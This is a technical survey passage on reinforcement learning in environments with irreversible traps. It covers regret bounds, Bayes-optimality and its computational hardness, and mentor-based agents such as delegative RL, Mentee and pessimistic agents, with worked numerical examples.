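| Leaving at step $k$ costs $k$ steps | No | No | No | No |
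| Battery dies at step 1,000 regardless | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Heaven or hell, no reset | No | No | No | No |

Of these assumptions, value-stability is probably the easiest to defend outside a simulator. A delivery company that loses a van can't get that van back, but it can buy another and earn as much as before. The assumption fails when what was lost can't be replaced, or when replacing it takes longer and longer as the company grows. It also has to hold after every possible history, which the agent can't confirm from experience.

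For environments where an agent can't recover from mistakes, Ryabko and Hutter propose a lower standard. They compare the agent with the best average reward still achievable from the worst position it could have reached. In the multichain example, where the rooms give rewards of 0.8 and 0.3, the standard is 0.3. In the heaven-or-hell pair it is 0, which every policy meets.

Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, call value-stability restrictive and make no such assumption. Their agent acts optimally for the most promising environment that still fits its history. In a finite class of deterministic environments, its value falls below the optimum by more than a chosen tolerance at only a limited number of steps. For two environments, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a tolerance of 0.001 in normalised value, the limit is about 1,380 steps. But the optimum is the best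 the agent can still achieve from its current position, so going to hell in the heaven-or-hell pair counts as only one such step.

### Recent regret bounds

Most work on regret in MDPs is limited to communicating MDPs. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) makes this assumption because the best long-run average reward is then the same from every starting state. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) and *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) include the restriction in their titles.

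The usual definition of regret in this field already relies on a similar assumption. *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines it as $Tg^{*}$ minus the reward collected, where $g^{*}$ is the best long-run average reward. In the heaven-or-hell pair, $g^{*}$ is 1 before the first move and 0 in hell. Applying the definition there requires choosing the position from which to calculate $g^{*}$, and calculating it from hell would leave the agent's loss out of the regret.

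An exception is the work of Plaut and colleagues, who prove sublinear regret for multichain MDPs, including those with traps. Their agent can ask for help before making a fatal mistake, so it doesn't have to recover from one.

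## Is optimality relative to a prior a workable goal when traps exist?

An agent that can't count on recovering from its mistakes, and has nobody to ask, can still aim for Bayes-optimality, the highest expected reward under its own prior. Leike (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, defines the Bayes-optimal policy as $\pi^{*}_{\xi} = \arg\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_{\xi}$, the policy with the highest value in the Bayesian mixture $\xi$. This definition still works when traps exist, because every policy has an average value under the prior, and the risk of falling into a trap only lowers that average. The definition compares the agent only with policies that face the same uncertainty.

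Bayesian regret compares the agent with better-informed policies, but minimising it is equivalent to maximising expected utility, as Kosoy points out in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). The regret is the average of $V^{*}_{\nu}$ over the prior minus the average of $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$, and only the second average depends on the policy.

### A safe income or a door

Suppose an agent can either take a safe action that pays $s$ per step forever or open a door that leads to heaven with probability $p$ and otherwise to hell. Staying outside has value $s$ and opening the door has value $p$, so a Bayes-optimal agent opens it only if $p > s$, whatever the discount factor. Delaying doesn't help, because earning $s$ for $k$ steps and then opening the door is worth $(1-\gamma^k)s + \gamma^k p$, which lies between $s$ and $p$.

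This rule isn't especially cautious. With $s = 0.5$ and $p = 0.51$, the agent accepts a 49% chance of hell for an expected gain of 0.01. If the safe action yields 0.99, the agent accepts a risk of at most 1%. A designer who wants more caution has to build it into the rewards, for example by assigning a reward of at least 0.99 per step to every outcome short of ruin.

#### Adding a warning sign

Now put a warning light above the door. If hell is behind the door, the light is on with probability 0.9. If heaven is behind it, the light is on with probability 0.2, as a false alarm. Let $p = 0.6$ and $s = 0.5$, so that the agent would open the door without the light. By Bayes' rule,

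$$P(\text{heaven} \mid \text{on}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.2}{0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.9} = 0.25, \qquad P(\text{heaven} \mid \text{off}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.8}{0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.1} \approx 0.92$$

The agent stays outside if the light is on and opens the door if it is off. Its chance of going to hell falls from 40% to 4%. It reaches heaven with probability 0.48 and keeps the safe income with probability 0.48, so its expected value is $0.48 + 0.48 \times 0.5 = 0.72$, compared with 0.6 without the light. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it would give up as many as 18 steps of reward to see the light before deciding.

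The light doesn't always change the decision. In terms of odds, the agent opens the door if

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times L > \frac{s}{1-s}$$

where $L$ is the probability of what it saw if heaven is behind the door, divided by the probability of the same sight if hell is. For this light, $L$ is 8 when it is off and about 0.22 when it is on. The prior probability of heaven must then exceed the following thresholds:

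| Safe reward $s$ | Without a light | Light off | Light on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.818 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.529 | 0.976 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.925 | 0.998 |

With a safe reward of 0.5, an agent that starts with $p = 0.01$ stays outside even if the light is off. It would open the door only if three independent lights were all off.

Researchers in planning use a similar problem, called Tiger, as a standard test. An agent stands in front of two doors, one of which hides a tiger. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, and opening the other gives $-100$. Listening gives $-1$ and indicates the correct door with probability 0.85. After the agent listens once, opening the door that seems safe has an expected reward of $-6.5$. After two sounds that agree, the expected reward is about 6.7.

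In both problems the agent knows the error rates, but before it has opened any door, these also come from its prior.

### What the calculation costs

The door example takes one line of arithmetic because the agent makes a single decision. In a longer problem, the agent has to plan for everything it might learn and how it would respond. If the problem is small and the list of possible worlds is finite, software for planning under partial observation can compute a Bayes-optimal policy exactly. Arumugam and Singh, in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, describe exact solutions as intractable in general, which is why much of the literature looks for approximations.

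Kosoy asks for less than an exact solution. She calls an algorithm asymptotically Bayes-optimal if its expected value approaches that of the Bayes-optimal policy as the discount factor $\gamma$ goes to 1. Such an algorithm is "weakly feasible" if its computing time grows polynomially with the number of hypotheses, each of which is an MDP with all its transition probabilities and rewards listed. This allows a lot of computation, since the list for 100 MDPs, each with 1,000 states and 4 actions, contains 400 million transition probabilities.

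#### Without traps

If no hypothesis contains a trap, posterior sampling (Thompson sampling for MDPs) meets this standard without solving the whole planning problem, because it plans for one sampled MDP at a time.

Averaged over the prior, the Bayes-optimal policy does at least as well as posterior sampling, but no better than following the optimal policy for the true MDP. Without traps, posterior sampling approaches that upper bound as $\gamma$ goes to 1, so the difference in average value between it and the Bayes-optimal policy vanishes.

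This argument fails when there is a trap. At the door with $p = 0.01$ and $s = 0.5$, the informed average is $0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0.5 = 0.505$, and the Bayes-optimal agent gets 0.5 by staying outside. Posterior sampling eventually opens the door, so if it resamples often enough relative to its horizon, its expected value is close to 0.01.

#### With traps

Kosoy at first didn't know whether some other algorithm could do better. Earlier hardness results for random environments ruled out only exact Bayes-optimality, and she knew of none for deterministic ones. She posed the question to theoretical computer scientists, and an answer largely settled it:

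- The problem is to find a policy whose expected discounted reward is close to the Bayes-optimal value, given an explicit list of $N$ finite MDPs and their prior weights.
- It is NP-hard even if all the MDPs are deterministic, and even if the policy may fall short by an amount of order $1/N$.
- So no algorithm can solve every such problem in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

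An example shows why traps make planning hard. An agent sets $n$ switches one after another, each to on or off. There are $N$ conditions, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 7 is on", and $N$ equally likely hypotheses. Under each hypothesis, only one of the conditions matters. The agent goes to heaven as soon as it meets that condition, and to hell if it sets every switch without meeting it.

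Until it reaches heaven, the agent sees the same thing under every hypothesis that is still possible, so its plan amounts to one fixed list of settings. With $\gamma$ close enough to 1, the value of the plan is almost exactly the share of conditions it fulfils. If $N = 100$ and some list fulfils every condition, the best value is about 1, while a list that misses any has a value of at most 0.99. A planner that always came closer than $1/N$ to the best value could therefore decide whether all the conditions can be fulfilled together. This is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard.

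If the agent can start again after the last switch, the trap disappears. The agent can set every switch to on in the first round and to off in the second. Each condition is met in at least one of these rounds, so the agent reaches heaven within $2n$ steps under every hypothesis. This strategy takes hardly any planning, and its value goes to 1 as $\gamma$ goes to 1.

Errors larger than order $1/N$ can be just as hard to avoid. If every condition involves exactly three switches, a theorem of Johan Håstad's implies that guaranteeing a value noticeably above 7/8 is NP-hard, even when some list fulfils every condition. This worst-case hardness doesn't mean that every quick method does badly, since tossing a coin for each switch fulfils 7/8 of such conditions on average.

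As of 2023, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* left open how closely the Bayes-optimal policy can be approximated and whether a solver for NP problems would be enough to find it. If finding it is harder than solving NP problems, Kosoy thinks a precise answer about approximation is less likely.

#### A case that may be tractable

Some priors with traps are learnable through safe experiments, but checking whether a given prior is one of them is NP-hard. Kosoy therefore looks for kinds of priors where the check is easy. In her "expanding safety envelope", each hypothesis comes with a list of actions that are safe if it is true. The agent takes only actions that are safe under every hypothesis it still considers possible. Its observations may rule out some hypotheses, which can add actions to the safe set.

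For example, a robot beside a frozen lake doesn't know whether the ice will hold. Walking along the shore and drilling a hole near the edge are both safe under every hypothesis. If the drill finds thick ice, and the ice holds under every hypothesis that predicts this finding, the robot can add crossing the lake to its safe actions.

Kosoy argues that, given an explicit list of hypotheses with their safe actions marked, one can check in polynomial time whether the agent will discover enough to act optimally. However, the agent is compared only with policies that use safe actions it can discover. With a rich prior, the agent could identify new safe actions only approximately, since some unlikely hypothesis would nearly always predict disaster.

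### Should agents give up on guarantees?

In 2018, Kosoy discussed these problems with Jessica Taylor, who had worked with Leike on agents that reason about one another. Kosoy presented the heaven-or-hell pair as a panel with two buttons, where anyone who doesn't choose within a minute goes to hell. She asked which assumption should exclude one of the two environments.

Taylor replied that neither should be excluded. She would give up asymptotic optimality and have the agent optimise expected utility under a fixed prior, much as AIXI does. She argued that asymptotic guarantees can suit bounded optimisation problems but "can't apply to civilization-level steering problems". She doubted that any asymptotically optimal agent would be useful and still have a decent chance of avoiding very bad outcomes.

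Kosoy wants a bound on regret. Unlike asymptotic optimality, regret counts what an agent loses by falling into a trap. A regret bound answers part of Taylor's objection, but such bounds exist only for learnable classes.

#### Why Kosoy wants more than a good average

A Bayes-optimal agent does well on average over many possible universes, but we observe only one. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* argues that, without a further guarantee, nothing explains why such an agent should do well in ours. Kosoy also worries about "Bayesian paranoia". An agent with a dogmatic prior, for example, might never lift its left arm for fear of hell. She notes that early experimenters with electricity and chemical reactions didn't know enough physics to be sure they wouldn't destroy the world, and she takes their success as evidence that some optimism in advance is justified.

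She also argues from evolution. It selected people for gathering berries and running away from lions, and their descendants can write software and design rockets. This would be less surprising if intelligence worked in most environments than if it worked only on average under some prior.

Taylor answered that evolution selects from many priors those that work, so an evolved agent's good prior is no coincidence. She conceded that this doesn't explain why any simple prior does well in our universe. Selection explains why we have such a prior, given that one exists, but it doesn't show that the prior will be right about a danger that no ancestor faced.

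#### Has humanity been lucky or careful?

Kosoy suggested that humanity avoids traps mainly because its environment is favourable. A small group can't easily ruin everyone, and large numbers of people rarely try the same unusual thing at once. History would then resemble learning with resets, where each human life is an episode. In billions of years, evolution has never produced a gene sequence that destroyed all life, which she took as a sign that large-scale destruction is hard.

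Taylor thought people avoid traps by thinking. Her examples were nuclear deterrence and the response to CFCs, which damaged the ozone layer. That response took scientific and political knowledge that nobody is born with or could discover alone in a lifetime. She added that most species have gone extinct, and that she wouldn't count it as a success if 99% of humans died and the rest rebuilt.

Kosoy replied that each generation can use what earlier ones learned. In her view, CFCs are weak evidence against her hypothesis, because a small group couldn't easily have used them to destroy humanity and, as far as she knew, governments acted only after some damage was visible. She distinguished this from risks that people have to handle correctly the first time. This distinction seems to concede the most important cases, since a record of surviving visible, gradual damage is weak evidence about whether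 people would survive damage that arrives all at once.

She then proposed a more careful assumption, that learning can proceed in stages, with each stage teaching enough about the next one's dangers to keep the risk of falling into a trap low. A weak learner explores first, with a small chance $\varepsilon_0$ per step of falling into a trap. After $T_0$ steps, a more powerful learner takes over with everything the first one observed and faces a small risk $\varepsilon_1$, and so on. If $\varepsilon_0$ is one in a million and $T_0$ is 10,000, the first stage has at most a 1% chance of ending in a trap.

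Taylor didn't object to studying such environments, but she expected that ours isn't one, so she wouldn't consider an algorithm safe here if it worked only in those environments. She also argued against posterior sampling with the example of an agent that gives 5% weight to a hypothesis under which nuclear war is beneficial. The agent would have a 5% chance of starting one in each learning period.

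#### An optimistic prior

Kosoy proposed changing the prior so that a hypothesis loses weight if an agent that starts out ignorant would do badly under it. Her formula multiplies the original weight by $e^{-\beta R}$, where $R$ is the regret of the agent's policy under that hypothesis and $\beta$ sets the degree of optimism. The policy and the new weights depend on each other, so they have to be found together.

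Taylor called this a hack and compared it to assuming that objects end up lower than expected instead of having a theory of gravity. The door example supports her criticism. Suppose $s = 0.5$, the original weight on heaven is 0.4, and $\beta = 10$. If the agent stays outside, its regret is 0.5 under the heaven hypothesis and 0 under the hell hypothesis, so the weight on heaven drops to about 0.4% and staying is optimal under the new weights. If it opens the door, the hell hypothesis loses weight, heaven rises to about 99%, and opening the door is optimal. The formula therefore justifies either choice, even though the agent has no new evidence about the door.

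Taylor preferred to start from known features of the world. Physical laws are the same everywhere, most effects of a local action fade, and small systems often behave like large ones, so people can test a danger on a small scale. Kosoy found these principles reasonable and thought some of them would make the world effectively reversible for humanity as a whole, provided nobody pushes it too hard in one direction. Her other approach, from her work on delegation, is to let the agent hand some decisions to an external advisor.

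Taylor's position is stronger for a decision that can be made only once. In the button-panel example, no algorithm has a useful regret guarantee, but maximizing expected utility at least means choosing the likelier button. Her proposal also requires a prior, which she agreed is hard to specify, and enough computation to use it. Kosoy suspected during the discussion that approximating Bayes-optimality with traps was infeasible, and the later hardness result supports that suspicion. An agent built on Taylor's proposal would therefore generally have to settle for an approximation.

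### How much depends on the prior

Even with unlimited computation, Bayes-optimality guarantees little about any single environment. No policy has a higher average value under the agent's prior. An informed policy can therefore do better in the true environment $\mu$ only if it does worse, on average, in the others. Since values lie between 0 and 1,

$$V^{*}_{\mu} - V^{\pi^{*}_{\xi}}_{\mu} \;\leq\; \frac{1 - w(\mu)}{w(\mu)}$$

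If the agent gives the true environment a weight of 0.99, it loses at most about 0.01. With a weight of 0.9 it loses at most about 0.11, and with a weight of 0.5 or less the bound is uninformative. Under AIXI's prior, an environment that takes 100 bits to describe starts with a weight of around $2^{-100}$. Experience can raise this weight and so tighten the bound. The tighter bound, however, covers only value from the agent's current position onward.

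The prior also determines whether the risks the agent accepts are reasonable. Suppose 1,000 agents face separate doors, and each assigns probability $p = 0.6$ to heaven and has a safe reward of 0.5. They all go in, which is Bayes-optimal however many of the doors actually lead to heaven. If 60% do, about 400 agents end up in hell, but the group averages 0.6 per step, more than the 0.5 it would have received outside. If only 30% do, about 700 end up in hell and the average is 0.3.

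## Can a mentor replace the assumption that mistakes are recoverable?

An agent in the heaven-or-hell pair has to choose before it has seen anything that distinguishes the two environments, and it can learn which one it is in only by risking hell. Suppose it can first ask a mentor, an outside adviser who knows where each action leads. The mentor answers $\beta$ in $\mu_1$ and $\alpha$ in $\mu_2$, so the agent's history differs between the environments before it chooses. If it follows the answer, it has no regret in either.

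This still requires an assumption, but now about the mentor. Suppose the class also contained $\mu_1$ with a mentor who wrongly answers $\alpha$. The agent would hear $\alpha$ both there and in $\mu_2$, and the original argument would apply again. A guarantee therefore has to exclude some mentors, just as the guarantees for recoverable environments exclude some traps.

Advice also teaches the agent nothing about actions that the mentor avoids in every environment. If the mentor never opens the closed door that leads to heaven in $\nu_+$ and to hell in $\nu_-$, the agent learns nothing about the door, however often it asks. Kosoy avoids this problem by requiring the mentor to take the best action at least occasionally, so the mentor sometimes opens the door in $\nu_+$. Cohen et al. and Plaut et al. compare the agent with the mentor instead of with the best policy, so an agent that stays outside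 in $\nu_+$ does well enough by their standard.

An agent that asks at every step and copies the answers does exactly as well as its mentor, but it saves the mentor no work. A useful guarantee also has to limit the number of questions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that no such guarantee is possible without further assumptions. In the worst case, an agent that asks at a vanishing share of its steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty.

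For example, suppose every step presents a new panel with two buttons, one of them fatal, and earlier panels give no clue about later ones. An agent that guesses at 20 panels has about a one in a million chance of surviving. The theorem is harder to prove than this example suggests, because it holds even if similar situations call for similar actions. The agent needs some way to apply old answers to new situations, and the main proposals differ in how they provide it.

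### Learning which actions are safe

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy gives the agent a finite list of $N$ hypotheses about an MDP with finitely many states. Each hypothesis describes how the environment responds to actions and how the mentor behaves. On each step the agent either acts or delegates. If it delegates, the mentor chooses the action, and the agent sees the action and the resulting state.

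The mentor must be "$\varepsilon$-sane", which means two things in every state:

- The mentor never takes an action that lowers the value still achievable in the long run.
- With probability greater than $\varepsilon$, the mentor takes an action that is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1.

Being $\varepsilon$-sane is a low standard of skill. On a bandit with ten levers, no pull has lasting effects, so a mentor who pulls levers at random is $\varepsilon$-sane for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.1. An agent that always delegated to this mentor would keep losing reward, so the agent has to do better than the mentor.

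According to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, an earlier result had a stricter requirement, that the mentor be more likely to choose the optimal action than any other single action.

#### The algorithm

The agent uses posterior sampling with a safety check:

1. It starts with equal weights on all $N$ hypotheses.
2. At the start of each interval of $T$ steps, it draws a hypothesis according to the current weights and plans to follow that hypothesis's optimal policy.
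3. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the mentor some chance of taking that action in the current state. If so, it takes the action. Otherwise it delegates.
4. After each step, it updates the weights and discards any hypothesis whose weight has fallen below a threshold $\eta$. If this removes the hypothesis it drew, it takes only actions that pass the check until the interval ends, and delegates when there are none.

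As long as the true hypothesis remains on the list, any action that passes the check is one the mentor might take, and a sane mentor takes only safe actions. In the heaven-or-hell pair, neither action passes at first, because the mentor never takes $\alpha$ in $\mu_1$ or $\beta$ in $\mu_2$. The agent delegates once, sees which action the mentor takes, and drops the wrong hypothesis.

Every delegation teaches the agent something on average. When the action the agent wants to take fails the check, the mentor takes that action with probability greater than $\varepsilon$ under the hypothesis the agent drew, but never takes it under at least one other hypothesis. Both hypotheses have weight at least $\eta$, so watching the mentor gives the agent expected information on the order of $\eta\varepsilon$. The agent starts with an uncertainty of only $\ln N$, so it delegates on the order of $\ln N/(\eta\varepsilon)$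 times.

Lowering the threshold $\eta$ makes the agent safer but takes more of the mentor's time. With ten hypotheses and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, setting $\eta = 0.01$ gives about 2,300 delegations, ignoring constants, and at most a 9% chance that the agent discards the true hypothesis. Lowering $\eta$ to 0.001 reduces this bound to 0.9% but raises the number of delegations to about 23,000.

#### The regret bound

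Kosoy chooses $\eta$ and $T$ to suit the discount factor $\gamma$ and proves that, whichever hypothesis is true, the normalised regret is at most

$$C\left(N^6 \ln N\left(\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon} + |\mathcal{A}|\right)(\bar{t}+1)\right)^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$$

Here $C$ is a constant, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, and a nonfatal mistake can lose the agent roughly $\bar{t}$ steps' worth of reward. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the regret goes to zero. The number of delegations grows on the order of $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$, while the number of steps that matter to the agent grows like $1/(1-\gamma)$. If the number of those steps increases 10,000-fold, the number of delegations increases about tenfold.

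The bound is informative only for extremely patient agents. With ten hypotheses, four actions, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\bar{t} = 9$ and $C = 1$, the factor in front of $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ is about 134, so the bound falls to 0.1 only when the agent plans about three trillion steps ahead. An actual agent may do much better, since the bound covers the worst case.

### Matching a mentor in every computable environment

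Mentee, which Cohen and colleagues introduced alongside their theorem about certain destruction, considers all computable environments, not just a finite list, and a countable class of policies the mentor might have. It lets the mentor act on some steps, and on the others it maximises expected reward under its current beliefs, as AIXI does.

Mentee considers periods of mentoring of every length $m$, which can start now or up to $m-1$ steps ago. The probability of handing over the current step as part of an $m$-step period that started $k$ steps ago is

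$$q_{m,k} = \frac{\min\{1,\; \eta\, G_{m,k}/m\}}{m^2(m+1)}$$

Here $G_{m,k}$ is the information that Mentee expected, at the start of the period, to gain from the whole period, and the constant $\eta$ controls how much Mentee explores. The total probability that Mentee hands the step to the mentor is the sum of $q_{m,k}$ over all lengths and starting times, which is never more than 1.

Inq uses a similar formula but looks for the plan that would teach it most, so it soon opens the closed door. Mentee counts only what it expects to learn while the mentor acts. At first it may expect the mentor to open the door, so it hands over control to find out. After watching the mentor stay outside many times, it expects to learn little from further handovers.

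Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, Mentee's probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero and its value is, in the limit, at least as high as the mentor's. They assume that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are in the two classes and that the effective horizon is bounded, as it is under geometric discounting.

The first result holds because there is only a finite amount of information to gain, which is also why Inq's exploration fades. Once there is almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, Mentee can accurately predict the reward the mentor's policy would bring. It also comes to predict its own reward accurately. If its own policy were worse, it would switch to acting as the mentor would.

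#### What the guarantee leaves out

Both values in the second result start from the history that Mentee itself has produced. If Mentee has entered hell, the mentor's policy also has value 0 there, so Mentee's value matches the mentor's.

This can happen even with a perfectly safe mentor. Suppose Mentee assigns a weight of 0.6 to heaven being behind the closed door and 0.4 to hell. The first time it acts without handing over to the mentor, it opens the door, because the expected reward of 0.6 is more than the 0.5 it gets by staying outside. It does this even if it has watched the mentor avoid the door a thousand times, because its beliefs about the mentor are independent of its beliefs about the environment, so it doesn't treat the mentor's avoidance as evidence of danger. In Kosoy's algorithm, the same avoidance would stop the agent from opening the door.

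Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only Mentee's exploration is safe, and that the agent may destroy itself while trying to collect reward. They present Mentee as proof that, in general environments, an agent can match its mentor while asking for less and less help.

#### The grid-world experiment

Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Mentee on 10-by-10 grids with walls, traps and reward dispensers. A dispenser gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 and was at least five moves from the start. Each cell contained a trap with probability 0.2, and a trap gave a reward of −30 on every later step. The agents initially considered each cell equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap.

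The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Mentee assumed that in each cell the mentor chose with equal probability from some set of directions. There were 15 possible sets for each of the 100 cells, which gave $15^{100}$ possible policies, including the mentor's actual policy. All agents planned six steps ahead with $\gamma = 0.99$.

Averaged over 20 simulated runs, Mentee earned more reward than Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, all of which explored until they fell into traps. It also earned more than its mentor, who wasn't seeking reward. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of its steps (± 2.5 percentage points). This share fell slowly, and after the mentor led Mentee away from a dispenser, Mentee's approximate planner was slow to bring it back.

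The result supports the claim that leaving exploration to a careful mentor keeps an agent out of traps that the other agents enter. But the experiment didn't include a plain Bayesian agent, which might also have avoided the traps by hardly moving. The mentor was also unusually easy to learn from, because it knew every trap and its behaviour fitted Mentee's assumptions exactly.

### Planning for the worst case

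Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, address the danger that remains when Mentee chooses its own actions. Their agent selects environments in descending order of the weight it assigns them, until their total weight exceeds $\beta$. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value across the selected environments. With $\beta = 0.95$ and weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it selects both the environment with heaven behind the closed door and the one with hell there. Opening the door has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent stays outside.

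To decide whether to defer, the agent samples one environment and one possible mentor policy from its beliefs. It lets the mentor choose the action if the sampled policy would earn more in the sampled environment than the agent's worst-case value plus a random margin, or if that worst-case value is 0. As with Mentee, the probability of deferring goes to zero, and the agent's value from its current history ends up at least as high as the mentor's.

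The additional guarantee concerns events that have never happened. For an event $E$ that a sufficiently fast program can recognise, the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause it is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true environment, and $c_E$ is the relative weight of an environment $\mu_E$ that behaves exactly like the true one until $E$ happens, then gives a reward of 0 forever. Until $E$ happens, the agent's observations can't distinguish $\mu_E$ from the true environment. So if $\beta$ is high enough, $\mu_E$ stays among the environments that the agent considers, and causing $E$ has a worst-case value of 0. The "try everything" lemma uses the same construction with heaven in place of hell, so the mimicking environment forces an agent to try an action rather than stopping it from doing so.

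The designers don't have to describe $E$ or even think of it. If they trust the mentor never to cause a certain disaster, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't cause it either, at any point in its life. But the agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. Under a prior like AIXI's, an event that takes 30 extra bits to describe has $c_E \approx 2^{-30}$. If $w(\mu) = 0.01$, limiting the risk to 1% requires $\beta$ to be within about $10^{-13}$ of 1. Letting the mentor act alone for a while first would raise the weight of the true environment, so $\beta$ could be lower.

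The guarantee applies to beneficial unprecedented events as well as disasters, so an agent this cautious would probably leave any new but useful step to its mentor. The exact agent is also intractable except for very simple classes of environments.

### Infinitely many states

Real situations rarely repeat exactly, so an agent can't ask a mentor about each one in advance. Plaut and colleagues describe each state by $n$ numbers, such as measurements or features of an image, and allow infinitely many states. The environment is an MDP that may contain traps, and nobody resets the agent. When the agent asks, the mentor shows which action they would take. The agent never observes its rewards, so it can't learn that another action is better than the mentor's.

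The agent applies old answers to new states through local generalization. If $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy and $P(s,a)$ gives the probabilities of the next state, then for any states $s$ and $s'$,

$$\left\| P(s, \pi^m(s)) - P(s, \pi^m(s')) \right\|_{TV} \leq L\,\|s - s'\|$$

The left side is the most that the probability of any set of next states can change if the agent in $s$ takes the action the mentor would take in $s'$. The constant $L$ limits how fast this change grows with the distance between the states. For example, a doctor's decision about a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly right for a similar 3 mm spot. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, size alone is a poor description, and the features must be chosen so that the two spots are further apart.

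The mentor's policy must also belong to a known class that an agent could learn if no mistake were fatal. Suppose the mentor is a driver who brakes whenever an obstacle is nearer than some fixed distance, which the agent doesn't know. This class of rules is simple by one standard measure, the VC dimension $d$, which is 1 here. But an adversary who chooses where each obstacle appears can keep placing them at distances where the agent is still unsure whether to brake. The theorem therefore assumes either that the class is simple by a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, or that transitions are "smooth", meaning they don't concentrate too much probability on any small set of states.

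#### Three reductions

The proof starts with an ordinary learning algorithm and builds up to an agent that can handle traps.

1. **From constant feedback to occasional questions.** The initial algorithm predicts the mentor's action and learns the right answer after every step. The new version asks at random, $k$ times in $T$ steps on average, and learns only from those answers. If the original makes at most $R(k)$ mistakes in $k$ steps, the new version makes at most $\frac{T}{k}R(k)$ on average in $T$ steps.
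2. **From few mistakes to few catastrophes.** The agent follows this algorithm only in familiar states. Before taking the suggested action, it checks its record of unfamiliar states in which it had to ask. If the mentor took the same action in a state no further away than $\varepsilon$, the agent takes it. Otherwise it asks, and follows the answer. A mistake can then add at most $L\varepsilon$ to the risk of catastrophe.
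3. **From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward.** If an algorithm keeps the total added risk below $r$ in every problem of this kind, its regret in the MDP is at most $(T+1)r$. The proof splits regret into two parts. One arises because the agent visits worse states than the mentor would, and the other because it chooses worse actions in the states it visits.

In a one-dimensional state space, with a million steps, $L = 1$ and an initial algorithm that makes at most one mistake, the agent asks about 31,600 questions at random, which leaves about 32 mistakes. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, each mistake adds at most 0.001 to the risk, for a total of about 0.032. Multiplied by a million steps, this gives a regret of about 32,000, or 0.032 per step.

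#### The rates

Setting $k = T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ and $\varepsilon = T^{-1/(n+1)}$ gives the final result, Theorem 10. The regret is at most on the order of

$$L\,T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\,(d\log T + \sigma^{+})$$

and the expected number of questions is at most on the order of

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\left(d + \sigma^{+} + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{diam}^n]\right)$$

The term $\sigma^{+}$ is larger if the transitions are less smooth, and it is 0 in the version that uses the Littlestone dimension. The diameter, $\mathrm{diam}$, is the greatest distance between any two states the agent visits. Both bounds are sublinear in $T$, but only barely when $n$ is large. The table shows $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, which is the regret or the number of questions per step if all other factors are ignored:

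| Dimension $n$ | Exponent of $T$ | Per step after a million steps | Steps until it falls to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 0.03 | $10^4$ |
| 2 | 5/6 | 0.10 | $10^6$ |
| 5 | 11/12 | 0.32 | $10^{12}$ |
| 10 | 21/22 | 0.53 | $10^{22}$ |
| 100 | 201/202 | 0.93 | $10^{202}$ |

The ignored factors loosen the bounds further. With $n = 2$ and $L = d = 1$, including the logarithm raises the regret bound after a million steps from 0.1 to about 1.4 per step, which is more than an agent can lose. If the visited states are up to 2 units apart, the diameter term in the bound on the number of questions is 1,024 for $n = 10$.

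The rates are slow because examples have to cover an $n$-dimensional space, not because the environment has traps. Plaut and colleagues point out that Ronald Ortner and Daniil Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for infinite MDPs in which every mistake is recoverable. In this comparison, the mentor replaces the assumption of recoverability without worsening the exponent. An initial set of recorded demonstrations could reduce the number of questions the agent asks the mentor.

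In the final version, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026, Plaut and colleagues say they may have given the first formal proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded and high-stakes environment without resets. Earlier regret guarantees with a mentor covered only environments with finitely many states. The bound by Odalric-Ambrym Maillard and colleagues (2019) depends on how bad an irreversible action can be and becomes linear in the worst case. Kosoy's bound grows with the number of hypotheses and doesn't include the number of states, although Plaut and colleagues write that it grows linearly with the number of states.

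### What each guarantee counts

Suppose an agent goes to hell on its first move and its mentor would have gone to heaven. Plaut and colleagues define regret against a mentor who runs separately from the same starting state, so the agent's regret after $T$ steps is $T-1$. Kosoy also counts the full loss, but measures it against the best policy. The value guarantees for Mentee and the pessimistic agent compare the agent with a mentor who takes over once the agent is in hell, so they count no loss from the second step on.

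| Agent | Environments | Compared with | Losses counted from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy's agent | A finite list of finite MDPs | The best policy | The start |
| Mentee | All computable environments | The mentor | The current history |
| Pessimistic agent | Any countable class that contains the truth | The mentor | The current history, but its limit on unprecedented events covers its whole life |
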